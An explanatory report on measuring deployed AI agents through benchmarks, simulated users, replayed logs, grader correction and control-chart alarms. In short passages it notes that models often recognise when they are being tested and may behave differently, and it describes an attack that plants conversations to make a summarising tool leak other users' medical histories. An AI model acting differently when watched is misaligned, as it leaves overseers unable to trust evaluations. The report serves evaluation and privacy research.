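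Contamination occurs when a model has seen the tasks or their solutions in training. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores after it found that leading models could reproduce the reference solutions from memory. It also found flawed tests in nearly 60% of the problems that models had failed to solve. The benchmark was therefore overstating some abilities and understating others.

Graders that reject valid solutions may disagree with the people the agent serves. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, asked people to play the customer in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ2-bench. These participants rated 70.6% of the runs that failed automatic grading as successful, and 33% of the runs that passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful. The grader was not always wrong when they disagreed, since customers see the agent's messages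 but not the database.

Finally, users react to the agent. A stored task may fix the customer's messages in advance, but a real customer who gets a long or confusing reply may lose patience, leave out a detail or give up. The UK AI Security Institute also reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that models often detect when they are being tested. They may therefore behave differently with customers.

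### CursorBench

Cursor built its own suite, CursorBench, to avoid these problems. Jain explains in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that the tasks come from Cursor Blame, a tool that traces committed code back to the request a developer made to the agent, so each task pairs a real request with code that an engineer kept. Many tasks come from Cursor's private code, which lowers the risk of contamination. Cursor uses agents as graders because short requests allow many valid solutions.

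The tasks are large and vague. The median solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench. The median description is 390 characters long, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in public benchmarks. In one task, an engineer complains that a job ended with the error "failed after 3 attempts" although its second and third attempts succeeded. The agent has to search the code and the production logs, which also contain irrelevant warnings, and trace the fault to a bug in a build tool. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a customer story about Cursor, describes another task that consists of a crash report and the word "fix". A third task tests whether the model will challenge a user who blames the wrong part of the program.

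This way of collecting tasks probably leaves out some of the agent's worst failures, because there is no committed code to trace when an engineer throws the agent's work away. Cursor's engineers may also ask the agent for different things than customers do, many of whom know less about how it works.

Cursor updates the suite every few months. According to Cursor's changelog, version 3.0 covered editing, restructuring and bug fixing. Later versions added planning, code review, instruction following and tool use, and version 4.0 introduced longer problems. Version 4.1 revised the instruction-following tasks and gave agents more time.

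Refreshing a benchmark keeps its tasks current but means that scores from different versions aren't directly comparable. GPT-5.6 Sol at low effort scored 24.6% on Cursor's version 4.0 and 23.0% on version 4.1, while Muse Spark 1.3 at minimal effort fell from 24.3% to 21.3%. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 72.9% when Cursor first tested it, but its successor, Fable 5.2, scores 61.3% on version 4.1, most likely because Cursor had made the tasks harder. This is another reason to rerun the old variant alongside the new one.

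The choice of benchmark can change which model a team picks. In the same harness, GPT-5.2 beat Claude Opus 4.5 on CursorBench (56.5% to 48.4%) but lost to it on SWE-bench Multilingual (68.3% to 73.8%). Only live results can show which ranking better predicts how the models perform for Cursor's users.

Jain reports that CursorBench rankings match developers' experience, as measured by Cursor's live metrics, more closely than public benchmarks do. Jain supports this with a chart but gives no correlation coefficient, and describes the live metrics only as proxies for the quality of the agent's output and interactions.

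Cursor also selects the benchmark's tasks and graders and decides which live metrics count. *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?*, a critical essay on CursorBench, objects that outsiders cannot verify any of the claims and that the suite measures how well a model works inside Cursor's software. Cursor sells its own models too. In March 2026, its Composer 2 beat Claude Opus 4.6 on CursorBench (61.3% to 58.2%) but lost to it on SWE-bench Multilingual (73.7% to 75.8%).

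There is little sign that Cursor rigs the suite in its own favour, since version 4.0 ranked its later model, Composer 2.5, 73rd with 27.7%. But a company that keeps revising its tasks while watching live results can unintentionally end up with tasks that fit results it has already seen. A convincing test would be to freeze the suite, publish its predictions and then compare them with later experiments. Cursor could do this, since it already runs controlled experiments, including one that removed the agent's semantic search tool. Until it does, its claim is plausible, but the public evidence for it is weak. CursorBench may still be a very good guide to Cursor's own decisions, because Cursor's staff can see the numbers that outsiders can't.

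### Offline scores compared with experiments

In *A/B Agent*, Jiang, Xia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to score proposed changes to a large shopping platform's recommendation system, then compared the scores with A/B test results. The correctness scores had a correlation of 0.742 with the measured outcomes and an AUC of 0.882. The AUC is the chance that a proposal that improved the main metric scored higher than one that worsened it, so guessing would give 0.5. The model's overall scores were slightly less predictive, with a correlation of 0.668 and an AUC of 0.870.

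Jiang and colleagues do not state how many proposals the correlation of 0.742 covers, so it is hard to know how far to trust it. The 95% interval would run from 0.45 to 0.89 with 20 proposals, and from 0.69 to 0.79 with all 310 strategies in their dataset. The analogy with agent testing is also loose, because the judge read business strategies, such as a new ranking formula, and never scored an agent's runs, such as a support agent's handling of a refund.

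A study at Meta comes closer to a release decision. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict whether a user would return to an AI assistant within six hours of a conversation. They ran each candidate version of the assistant on 4,832 stored conversations, averaged the classifier's scores and compared differences in the average score with seven-day engagement in A/B tests. They computed every offline score before the corresponding A/B test began, but chose how to analyse the results afterwards.

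The classifier's raw scores were often wrong even when they showed a clear difference. Across eight experiments, they showed a clear difference in 72 of 113 comparisons. The live effect was significant in the same direction in 24 of those 72 cases, significant in the opposite direction in 31, and not significant in 17.

All 31 reversals came from comparisons between a stronger and a weaker class of model. Li and colleagues had already built a formula that combined the classifier's score with three other features, including whether the candidate's model belonged to a higher or lower class than the control's. Without retuning, the formula gave clear predictions for 75 of the same 113 comparisons. The experiments confirmed 58 of these predictions and contradicted none.

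Most of that improvement came from knowing the model's class, which doesn't help a team that, like the shop, is comparing two prompts on one model. Among the 78 comparisons within a class, the experiments confirmed 25 of the formula's 42 clear calls and 23 of the raw score's 40. If the shop's suite predicted live results as well as Meta's formula, about four in ten of its clear offline wins and losses would not show up as significant live effects, partly because some live experiments are too small to detect them.

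The evaluators that Meta's teams already used did worse than the formula. Li and colleagues tested five of them, a mixture of model graders and rule-based checks, on a separate set of 157 comparisons. They scored each on F1, which combines the share of an evaluator's predictions that were right with the share of real effects it found. The best of the five scored 46.7% and the worst 0%, while the formula scored 72.4%. A team can therefore rely on an evaluator for a long time without learning that it predicts almost nothing. Li and colleagues use even their best method only to choose which candidates to test in an experiment.

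### Replaying logged conversations

Experiments are slow and expose customers to untested changes, so teams look for substitutes for live users, such as running the new variant on logged conversations. This at least makes the test cases representative of recent use.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a June 2026 paper, describes how OpenAI used replay to forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release. For kinds of misbehaviour whose live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, according to the researchers' post about the paper. A baseline built from deliberately difficult prompts was right 54% of the time.

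There is weaker evidence that replay is more accurate than a simpler forecast, which assumes the new model will misbehave as often as the old one did. Replay was more accurate in 8 of 11 comparisons where rates had changed a lot, but a method with no advantage would do at least that well 11% of the time. Results across all categories were more mixed, according to The Daily Pac's *OpenAI's Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026). This is unsurprising, since the simpler forecast is already accurate where rates change little.

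Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested. The Daily Pac reports that GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations, but almost 100% of traditional tests such as SWE-bench.

The main weakness of replay is that the user's later messages are replies to the old agent. Suppose the old agent asked a customer whether a kettle arrived broken, and the customer wrote "Yes, this morning." If the new agent asks for the order number instead, the next logged message is still "Yes, this morning." Tool calls have the same problem, because the log contains results only for the calls the old agent made.

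Replay is therefore most reliable for judging a single reply to a real conversation history. Li and colleagues cut each logged conversation at a point where a strong and a weak assistant would probably respond differently, discarded the original reply and scored the new one. This can show that the new agent asked a better question about the kettle, but not whether the customer would have got the refund.

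### Simulated users

A simulated user is a second language model that plays the customer and can respond to whatever the new agent does. This lets evaluators test whole conversations, but the results depend on how closely the simulated customer resembles a real one.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer in the same 165 airline and retail tasks, with the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated customers. Most general-purpose models made the agent's job easier than people did. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, and 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% for people. Simulated customers also tended to volunteer names, email addresses and order numbers that real customers leave out until asked.

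The choice of simulator also affects the score. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept the agent fixed and changed only the model playing the customer, which moved the success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. They then gave 18 of the tasks to people in four countries. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of American participants on tasks it had failed in all five simulated runs, and with 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five. Selection explains part of the first gap between simulated and human results, because the agent failed some of those tasks five times by chance, but it is unlikely to explain both gaps.

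Simulation was also less accurate for some groups of customers. The average gap between simulated and real success rates was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The agent also succeeded less often with AAVE speakers, 39.4% of the time compared with 50.6% for Standard American English speakers. A shop that relied on simulated customers could miss that its agent serves some people worse than others.

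Inflated scores would matter less if every variant gained equally, because a comparison would still pick the right winner. *MirrorBench* (2026) cites an earlier study, SimulatorArena, that gives some support for this. Rankings based on simulated users correlated strongly with human rankings, although the study covered only maths tutoring and document writing. But an overly cooperative simulated customer can also hide an improvement. If the shop's new prompt makes the agent better at asking for missing order numbers, the test will show no gain when the simulated customer always supplies the number.

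It is not obvious how to make simulated users more realistic. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes simulators trained on real users' messages. Assistants scored substantially lower with these simulators, which exposed weaknesses that cooperative ones had hidden. Zhou, Sun and colleagues also found lower success rates with models specialised in imitating people, but they attribute this to the models' trouble following the instructions for their role, so lower scores do not necessarily mean that a simulator is more realistic. When they rewrote a general model's prompt to correct the differences they had found, its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

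Even the checks on simulated users can miss serious faults. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, planted ten kinds of fault in simulated users, such as approving broken work or pursuing the wrong goal. Four existing sets of checks detected six, five, six and none of the faults. None of the four detected a simulated user that favoured one agent over another, which is probably the worst fault for a team comparing two variants. The paper's own checks caught all ten, but the same researchers had designed both the faults and the checks.

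Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. The shop could ask employees outside the engineering team to act as customers.

### Reweighting old logs

Off-policy evaluation uses logged conversations without replaying or simulating them. It estimates how a new variant would have performed by giving extra weight to conversations in which the old agent happened to act as the new one would. Wu, Herlihy and colleagues (2026), in *GrowthHacker*, describe the standard estimator, inverse probability weighting:

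ρ = π_new(a | x) / π_old(a | x)

estimated success rate = average of ρ × r

Here x is the situation, a is the action the old agent took, and r is the result (1 if the conversation was resolved, 0 if not). The two π terms are the probabilities that the new and old agents would take action a in situation x.

Suppose the old agent offers a replacement for one broken item in six and a refund for the rest, while the new agent offers a replacement for one in three. Each logged conversation with a replacement gets a weight of (1/3)/(1/6) = 2, and each one with a refund gets (2/3)/(5/6) = 0.8. If the shop knows the old agent's probabilities exactly, the weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the new agent's success rate.

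Uneven weights make the estimate noisier. The effective sample size is approximately the number of conversations divided by the average squared weight, or second moment. In this example the second moment is 1/6 × 2² + 5/6 × 0.8² = 1.2, so 1,000 logged conversations provide about as much information as 833 conversations with the new agent, which is a modest loss for a single decision.

But an agent makes many decisions, and the weight of a whole conversation is the product of the ratios at every step. If the ratios are independent and each has a second moment of 1.2, the weight after T steps has a second moment of 1.2^T.

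| Steps | Second moment | Effective sample from 1,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 833 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 402 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 162 |
| 20 | 38.3 | 26 |
| 50 | 9,100 | less than 1 |

Over 20 steps, a small difference at each step cuts the effective sample about 38-fold, from 1,000 conversations to the equivalent of 26. The standard error of a 70% success rate then rises from 1.45 points to about 9, so the shop could not distinguish any realistic improvement from chance.

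Real agents are harder to evaluate this way than the example suggests. They write free text, so two variants may almost never produce the same message, which makes the ratios extreme. If the old agent never offered replacements, weighting cannot show how customers would respond to them.

Wu and colleagues also describe estimators that rely less on weights. The direct method trains a model to predict the result of each action and averages its predictions for the new agent, so its accuracy depends on that model. The doubly robust estimator starts from those predictions and uses the weights to correct their errors. It is unbiased if either the predictions or the recorded probabilities are correct, but over 20 steps the same very large weights multiply any errors in the predictions.

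Off-policy evaluation works best for a single choice among a few options, such as which help article the agent shows first. The shop would need to record each option's probability when the agent chooses, because it usually cannot reconstruct the probabilities later.

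## What live monitoring records and how it is scored

Suppose a customer tells the shop's agent that two kettles arrived broken and asks for a refund. The agent's first attempt to look up the order times out, but its second succeeds. It refunds only one kettle and replies that the money is on its way. The customer writes "Thanks" and closes the chat.

The trace also records the timings, the cost and the variant that ran. The shop can score this conversation in several ways, which give different results. The error log shows one timeout, from which the agent recovered. The customer left no rating. The shop's software counts the conversation as resolved because the customer didn't repeat the request or ask for a person. The shop gets its first sign that the agent failed a week later, when the customer notices the missing money and writes again.

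### Four kinds of signal

| Signal | Examples | When it arrives | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | Tool errors, response time, cost | Seconds | Wrong answers delivered smoothly |
| Explicit feedback | Ratings, bug reports | Minutes to days | Most users, who send none |
| Behavioural | Rephrasing, abandonment, escalation to a person | Minutes, or days for a repeat contact | Mistakes the user hasn't noticed |
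| Verified outcome | The right refund in the payment system | Hours to weeks | Requests with no checkable result |

Operational signals cover every conversation and are easy to collect. Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, describe how Cursor tracks response time, token use and tool calls. They consider these measures useful but no substitute for knowing whether the agent did a good job. Tool errors can degrade the model's later decisions because the error message stays in the text the model reads. Cursor treats every unknown error as a bug in the harness and sorts expected errors by cause, such as a mistaken argument from the model or an outage at a provider. The cause is not always clear. For example, a search may time out because the tool is slow, or because the codebase is huge and the model wrote an inefficient query.

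Users rarely give explicit feedback. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied nine weeks of logs from 372 developers who used a coding agent inside Google. The developers rated about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, across 2% of conversations. At 2%, the shop would get ratings on 20 of its 1,000 daily conversations. Even if those 20 customers were typical, a satisfaction rate of 70% would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

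Behavioural signals are more plentiful but harder to interpret. A customer who leaves without replying may have got the answer or given up. Escalating to a person is a failure if the agent could have issued the refund itself, but correct if the shop's policy sends suspected fraud to an employee. Conversations in which Google's developers expressed frustration lasted about 10 turns, compared with 4 for neutral ones, but difficult tasks also take more turns. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found some form of feedback in more than half of users' later messages in long conversations. The paper reports mixed results from using that feedback to improve a model.

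Verified outcomes are the most trustworthy signal, but they take time. If the shop counts a request as resolved only when the customer doesn't return within seven days, it cannot score Monday's conversations until the following Monday. It also has to wait the full seven days for every variant. Otherwise a variant released yesterday will look better than the old one because its customers have had less time to come back.

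### Cursor's two measures of quality

Cursor uses two indirect measures of whether its coding agent did a good job. The first, Keep Rate, is the share of the agent's proposed code that remains in the user's codebase after fixed intervals. For the second, a language model reads the user's next messages and judges whether the user was satisfied. Heule and Katz regard moving on to the next feature as a strong sign of success, and pasting in a stack trace (the report a program prints when it crashes) as a reliable sign of failure.

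Keep Rate falls when a team deletes good code because its plans changed. This is probably common, since most code changes don't fix defects. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tracked 854,139 lines that agents and people had added to 215 open-source repositories. About one in four of the later commits that changed those lines fixed a defect, and the proportion was similar for agent and human code.

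Reformatting can also be mistaken for rejection. In one commit that Rahman and colleagues examined, a developer restyled 128 lines written by the coding agent Devin, and 111 of the changes affected only names, values or formatting. Across the dataset, 18.8% of edits to a line's content changed only whitespace. Heule and Katz don't explain whether Keep Rate counts reformatted lines as lost.

Code may also change because the work is going well. When Devin modified its own merged code, it usually did so within days. Rahman and colleagues read 20 of these modifications and found that 14 continued the original work, for example by completing a feature or moving to the next item in a series. A user who likes an agent's first draft and asks it to build on that draft could therefore lower the agent's Keep Rate.

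Bad code that nobody checks inflates Keep Rate. If the agent writes a faulty routine for leap years, the code may sit untouched until the next 29 February, and it will count as a full success.

When Cursor compares two variants, unnoticed bugs are a more serious source of error than cancelled projects. One variant may write bugs that are harder to spot, and would then get a higher Keep Rate because of them. If Cursor assigns users at random, cancelled projects should lower both Keep Rates about equally, which adds noise but favours neither variant.

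The result also depends on how long the measurement runs. In their earlier study of the same code, Rahman and colleagues found no difference between agents' code and people's code in the first 14 days. By the end of the study, at least five months after each merge, later commits had changed 28.0% of the agents' lines and 34.5% of people's.

Lines of code from one project also tend to change together. When Rahman and colleagues compared Devin's code with human code across repositories and treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses showed Devin's code changing significantly sooner. Only 3 did when they accounted for lines in the same repository changing together. A team that measures code retention should therefore cluster its standard errors by user or repository, even if it has many lines.

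The model's scores for user replies arrive much sooner, often within minutes, but they can also be wrong or missing. A user may move on happily without having run the code, and a stack trace may come from a fault that existed before the agent touched it. Nam and colleagues found that their model often misread pasted error messages as displeasure, so they scored only the words the developer had typed. About a third of the conversations in their logs had only one user message, so there was no reply to score.

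Nam and colleagues compared their model's labels with human ones, and 75% matched. Agreement was highest, at 85%, for messages the model had labelled negative, so those are a good place to look for problems. But the model labelled about 75 of every 100 messages neutral, and people disagreed with a quarter of the neutral labels they checked. If that sample was typical, the model missed some feeling in about 19 messages per 100 and correctly identified it in about 7. The study used Gemini 1.5 Flash, an old model, and a current one would probably do better.

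A developer's average sentiment also had only a weak correlation, 0.15, with whether they used the agent again in the following weeks.

Using both measures helps with cancelled projects, because the user's reply may show satisfaction even if the code later disappears. It doesn't help with the leap-year bug, since both measures depend on somebody noticing it. To detect the bug, Cursor would need a verified outcome, such as a test of the code or a later bug report traced to the lines the agent wrote.

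### Which traces to read

Nobody can read 1,000 traces a day. Which ones the shop should read depends on whether it wants to measure how common faults are or find examples to fix.

Random samples are useful for estimating rates because every conversation has the same chance of selection, but they often miss rare faults. If a fault affects one conversation in 200, or about five customers a day, a random sample of 100 conversations has a 61% chance of containing no example of it.

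Reviewers find more problems per hour when they read flagged conversations rather than a random sample. The shop's software might flag conversations with a low rating, a repeated request or an unusual number of tool calls. hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a guide for engineers, warns that classifiers tend to catch the kinds of faults they were built to detect, and that user feedback leaves out problems users don't report. It recommends including some random traces in every batch so that reviewers can discover faults the existing signals miss.

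The shop can combine the two approaches and still estimate a rate, provided it records how it chose each trace. Suppose that in one week its software flags 700 of 7,000 conversations. Employees read 100 of the flagged conversations and find 40 faulty, then read 100 of the other 6,300 and find 3 faulty. The raw rate, 43 out of 200, is 21.5%, which is far too high because half the sample came from the suspicious tenth of the traffic. The remedy is to weight each group by its share of all conversations:

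fault rate = 0.10 × 40% + 0.90 × 3% = 6.7%

Equivalently, each trace gets a weight of one divided by its chance of selection, so a flagged conversation has a weight of 7 and an unflagged one has a weight of 63.

The weighted estimate has a standard error of 1.6 points. A purely random sample of 200 would have had a similar standard error, 1.8 points, but would have turned up only about 13 faulty conversations instead of 43. Only three of the 43 came from the unflagged group, but by this estimate that group accounts for 40% of all the faults, which the shop would have missed if it had read only flagged conversations.

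### Correcting a model grader

A model grader can score every conversation, but it makes mistakes. Its sensitivity is the share of faulty conversations that it flags, and its specificity is the share of sound conversations that it passes. The flagged rate mixes correct flags with false alarms:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

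true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the grader flags 12% of the shop's conversations, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The true rate of faulty conversations is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07/0.75, or 9.3%. More than a third of the flagged conversations have no fault.

False alarms matter even more for rare events. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) draws on an analysis of 250,000 conversations and reports that about 0.002% of conversations contained requests that broke its election rules. In a sample of that size, 0.002% is five conversations. A grader that wrongly flagged one conversation in 10,000 would add about 25 false alarms.

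If a grader treats two variants differently, it can create a false difference between them, and the same formula gives the size of that difference. Suppose the shop's new prompt makes the agent wordier, and the grader more often mistakes long, sound replies for faulty ones. The grader's specificity falls to 0.93 for the new variant, while its sensitivity stays at 0.80 and the true fault rate stays at 9.3%. The grader now flags 0.80 × 9.3% + 0.07 × 90.7% = 13.8% of conversations, so the new variant looks 1.8 percentage points worse than the old one even though both have the same true fault rate.

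With 5,000 conversations per variant, the false difference would be 2.7 standard errors, enough to count as significant. Correcting both variants with the old specificity increases the difference from 1.8 points to 2.4, because the formula divides it by 0.75.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting two models' scores with the same grader error rates can make the comparison between them less accurate. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. A model grader's raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and the shared correction put it 33 points behind. The grader did little better than guessing on Gemma's answers. Its Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus one, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect) was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen.

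Fiedler recommends reporting J for each variant, with a confidence interval for the difference. A clear difference rules out sharing the correction, but the lack of one doesn't make sharing safe. On maths questions, the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction showed an 8.9-point gap between two models that were almost equally accurate. The shop should therefore have people label conversations from both variants.

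Those labels also limit how precise the result can be. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here p is the share of n conversations that the grader flags, and θ is the corrected rate. The grader's specificity, q₀, is estimated from m₀ conversations that people labelled sound, and its sensitivity, q₁, from m₁ that people labelled faulty. Scoring more conversations with the grader increases n, which shrinks only the first term.

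Suppose employees label 200 random conversations, of which about 19 are faulty, and the grader scores another 1,000. The correction removes the grader's bias, but the corrected rate has a standard error of 2.7 points. The shop would get a more precise estimate from the 200 human labels alone, with a standard error of 2.1 points.

A method called PPI++, which Fiedler also tested, uses the same labels better:

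estimate = human fault rate + λ × (grader's rate on the other conversations − grader's rate on the labelled ones)

The multiplier λ is larger for a better grader and close to zero for a useless one, so a poor grader does little harm. In the shop's case, the standard error falls to about 1.6 points. Fiedler found PPI++ the most reliable of the methods tested. In the biology example, however, it correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated the lead at 14.9 points, three times the true gap.

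The older formula's one advantage is that the shop can reuse last month's labels even if faults have since become more common. Lee and colleagues show that it remains unbiased in that case, while PPI++ needs labelled conversations that resemble the current ones. But the older formula still assumes that the grader's error rates haven't changed, which analysts often cannot check. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured a grader's errors on 164 pairs of comments on scientific papers and applied the correction to 65,704 pairs. Some of the 65,704 were comparisons between two human reviewers, a type missing from the 164, and the paper acknowledges that it did not test whether the error rates carried over.

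Human labels are imperfect too, but using several language models as graders doesn't replace them. Rahman and colleagues had three models classify why developers had changed code. The majority answer matched a human label 86% of the time when all three models agreed and 54% of the time when only two did. The models shared many of their errors, so a majority vote was hardly better than the best single model. Their disagreements still helped identify the cases that most needed human review.

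### Privacy limits on reading traces

Labelling traces means reading what customers wrote, which may include addresses, health problems or company secrets. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) notes that unusual wording can identify a person even after names are deleted, and concludes that companies also need to restrict access and keep less data.

Large AI companies often use software instead of people to read users' conversations. OpenAI ran automatic classifiers on ChatGPT conversations without human review for *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). For *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of Bing Copilot, Microsoft removed personal details such as phone numbers and email addresses before giving researchers the data. The researchers analysed only the outputs of classifiers and reported figures that each covered more than 200 users.

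The Anthropic Insights tool uses one model to describe each conversation without personal details. It then groups similar descriptions, discards small groups and has another model summarise the rest. Outside researchers can design studies with the tool, but Anthropic collects the data itself and gives them only aggregate results, according to its *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026).

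Summaries can still leak private information. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of the tool by adding conversations designed to make its summaries reveal the contents of other people's conversations. They extracted the medical history from up to 65% of the artificial patient chats they targeted, knowing only the patient's age, gender and one symptom. An outside audit for Anthropic had failed to identify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that it didn't consider attackers who plant conversations. Their attack shows that several layers of filtering don't guarantee privacy, though it isn't evidence that anyone has extracted data from the live system, where an attacker might need to insert a very large number of conversations.

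Some business customers don't allow the AI company to keep their conversations, which prevents it from looking for misuse. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced a compromise in which the data stays in cloud storage the customer controls.

Privacy rules also make graders harder to correct, because they limit the trusted labels needed to measure a grader's sensitivity and specificity. hamel.dev advises teams to look first for real conversations they are allowed to read, such as those from customers who agree to share them, then to work with experts who already have access, then to use redacted traces and, as a last resort, synthetic ones. Redaction can remove evidence a reviewer needs. If the shop deletes order numbers, a reviewer can't tell whether the agent refunded the right order. Customers who agree to share their conversations may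 also differ from those who refuse, so the grader's error rates on their conversations may not apply to everyone else's.

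## Telling a real decline from normal variation

If the shop's resolution rate falls from 70% on Monday to 67% on Tuesday, the agent may have got worse, or the drop may be due to chance. To tell which, the shop needs a baseline (the rate it expects when nothing is wrong) and an alarm threshold (the distance from the baseline at which somebody investigates). A tighter threshold shortens the detection delay, which is the time between the start of a decline and the alarm, but causes more false alarms.

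### Setting the threshold

The usual tool is the control chart, which Walter Shewhart proposed in the 1920s for monitoring quality in industry. It plots each day's result around a centre line, with limits normally set three standard errors above and below. NIST's *What are Control Charts?* describes the use of three standard errors as customary but arbitrary, since the choice depends on how many pointless investigations managers will accept.

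With 1,000 scored conversations a day at 70%, the daily standard error is 1.45 points, so the limits are 65.7% and 74.3%. If the agent never changes, its rate will cross one of them by chance on 0.27% of days, or about once in 370 days. Limits this wide keep false alarms rare, but they also miss most one-day drops well below 4.3 points. A true drop of 2 points has a 5% chance of setting off the alarm that day, and a drop of 3 points has an 18% chance. Limits of two standard errors would catch more of these drops but produce a false alarm about every 22 days.

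False alarms become more frequent when the shop monitors many metrics. With 40 alarms set at three standard errors, covering refunds, deliveries, response time, individual tools and so on, it should expect a false alarm about every nine days. To return to one every 370 days overall, it would have to widen each limit to about four standard errors, or 5.8 points for the resolution rate.

### Choosing a baseline

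The baseline is also an estimate. Shewhart's rule of thumb was to collect at least 25 samples under the same conditions before calling a process stable. For the shop, 25 days of conversations give a baseline with a standard error of 0.3 points, which is small enough to ignore.

The daily standard error may still be too small, because it covers only sampling error. The agent's true rate also varies from day to day as customers bring easier or harder problems. If that variation has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the daily rate has a total standard deviation of 2.1 points, and limits set at 4.3 points will produce a false alarm every 27 days instead of every 370. The shop should therefore calculate its limits from the past variation in its daily rates.

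When a metric varies in a regular pattern, such as by day of the week, each part of the pattern needs its own baseline. Suppose the agent resolves 73% of conversations at weekends and 68.8% on weekdays, which averages 70% over the week. A Saturday rate of 69% is 4 points below a normal Saturday, but only 1 point below the weekly average, so it would look ordinary against that average.

A baseline that moves with recent results can hide a slow decline. If the agent loses 0.1 points a day and the shop compares each day with the average of the previous seven, the expected gap is always 0.4 points, which is too small to trigger an alarm even though the agent loses 3 points a month. The chapters after *What is a Sequential Sampling Plan?* in NIST's handbook advise changing the limits only for a good reason, such as a major change to the process or at least 30 new data points with no known change.

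### Finding small drops that last

A lasting drop of 1.45 points, one standard error, means the shop resolves about 15 fewer conversations a day. The three-standard-error alarm takes 44 days on average to detect the drop, and by then about 640 more conversations have gone unresolved.

One old remedy is to also trigger an alarm on certain patterns, such as eight days in a row on the same side of the centre line. According to NIST, using the full set of these Western Electric Company rules raises the false alarm rate from one in 371 points to one in 92.

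A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, is more efficient because it adds up small shortfalls until they amount to strong evidence. For drops, the running total is

S(today) = max(0, S(yesterday) + baseline − today's rate − k)

The allowance k is usually half the drop the shop wants to detect. Subtracting it each day keeps ordinary variation from building up, and the total S never goes below zero, so a run of good days can't offset a later decline. The alarm goes off when S exceeds a limit h, usually four or five standard errors.

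To look for a drop of 1.45 points, the shop would set k at about 0.7 points and h at 7.25. Here is how the total might grow after such a drop.

| Day | Resolution rate | Shortfall minus k | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.1% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 67.4% | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 69.8% | −0.5 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 68.0% | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 67.9% | 1.4 | 4.3 |
| 6 | 70.4% | −1.1 | 3.2 |
| 7 | 67.6% | 1.7 | 4.9 |
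| 8 | 68.1% | 1.2 | 6.1 |
| 9 | 67.5% | 1.8 | 7.9 (alarm) |

No single day is even two standard errors below the baseline, so the ordinary chart would have shown nothing.

NIST gives the average delays for both charts. In the shop's units, with h at five standard errors, they are as follows.

| Lasting drop | Three-standard-error alarm | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 1.45 points | 44 days | 10.4 days |
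| 2.2 points | 15 days | 5.8 days |
| 2.9 points | 6.3 days | 4.0 days |
| 4.3 points | 2.0 days | 2.6 days |
| 5.8 points | 1.2 days | 2.0 days |

CUSUM detects small drops much faster than the ordinary chart and large ones slightly more slowly, so it makes sense to run both. A CUSUM that looks only for drops also gives fewer false alarms, about one every 930 days compared with one every 741 for the lower limit of the ordinary chart.

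Slow scoring adds to these delays. If the shop waits seven days to see whether a customer comes back, the CUSUM's average delay in detecting a 1.45-point drop rises from about 10 days to 17.

The figures also assume that days are independent and that the baseline is exactly right. Where those assumptions are doubtful, a team can calibrate the alarm on its own data. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) does this for CUSUM and four other detectors. Using only conversations in which nothing changed, it picks the most sensitive threshold for each detector that keeps false alarms under a set rate. The shop has less data, since a year of history gives only 365 daily points. That is enough to show that an alarm doesn't misfire every month, but not that it misfires once in 930 days.

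### Cursor's alarms for tool errors

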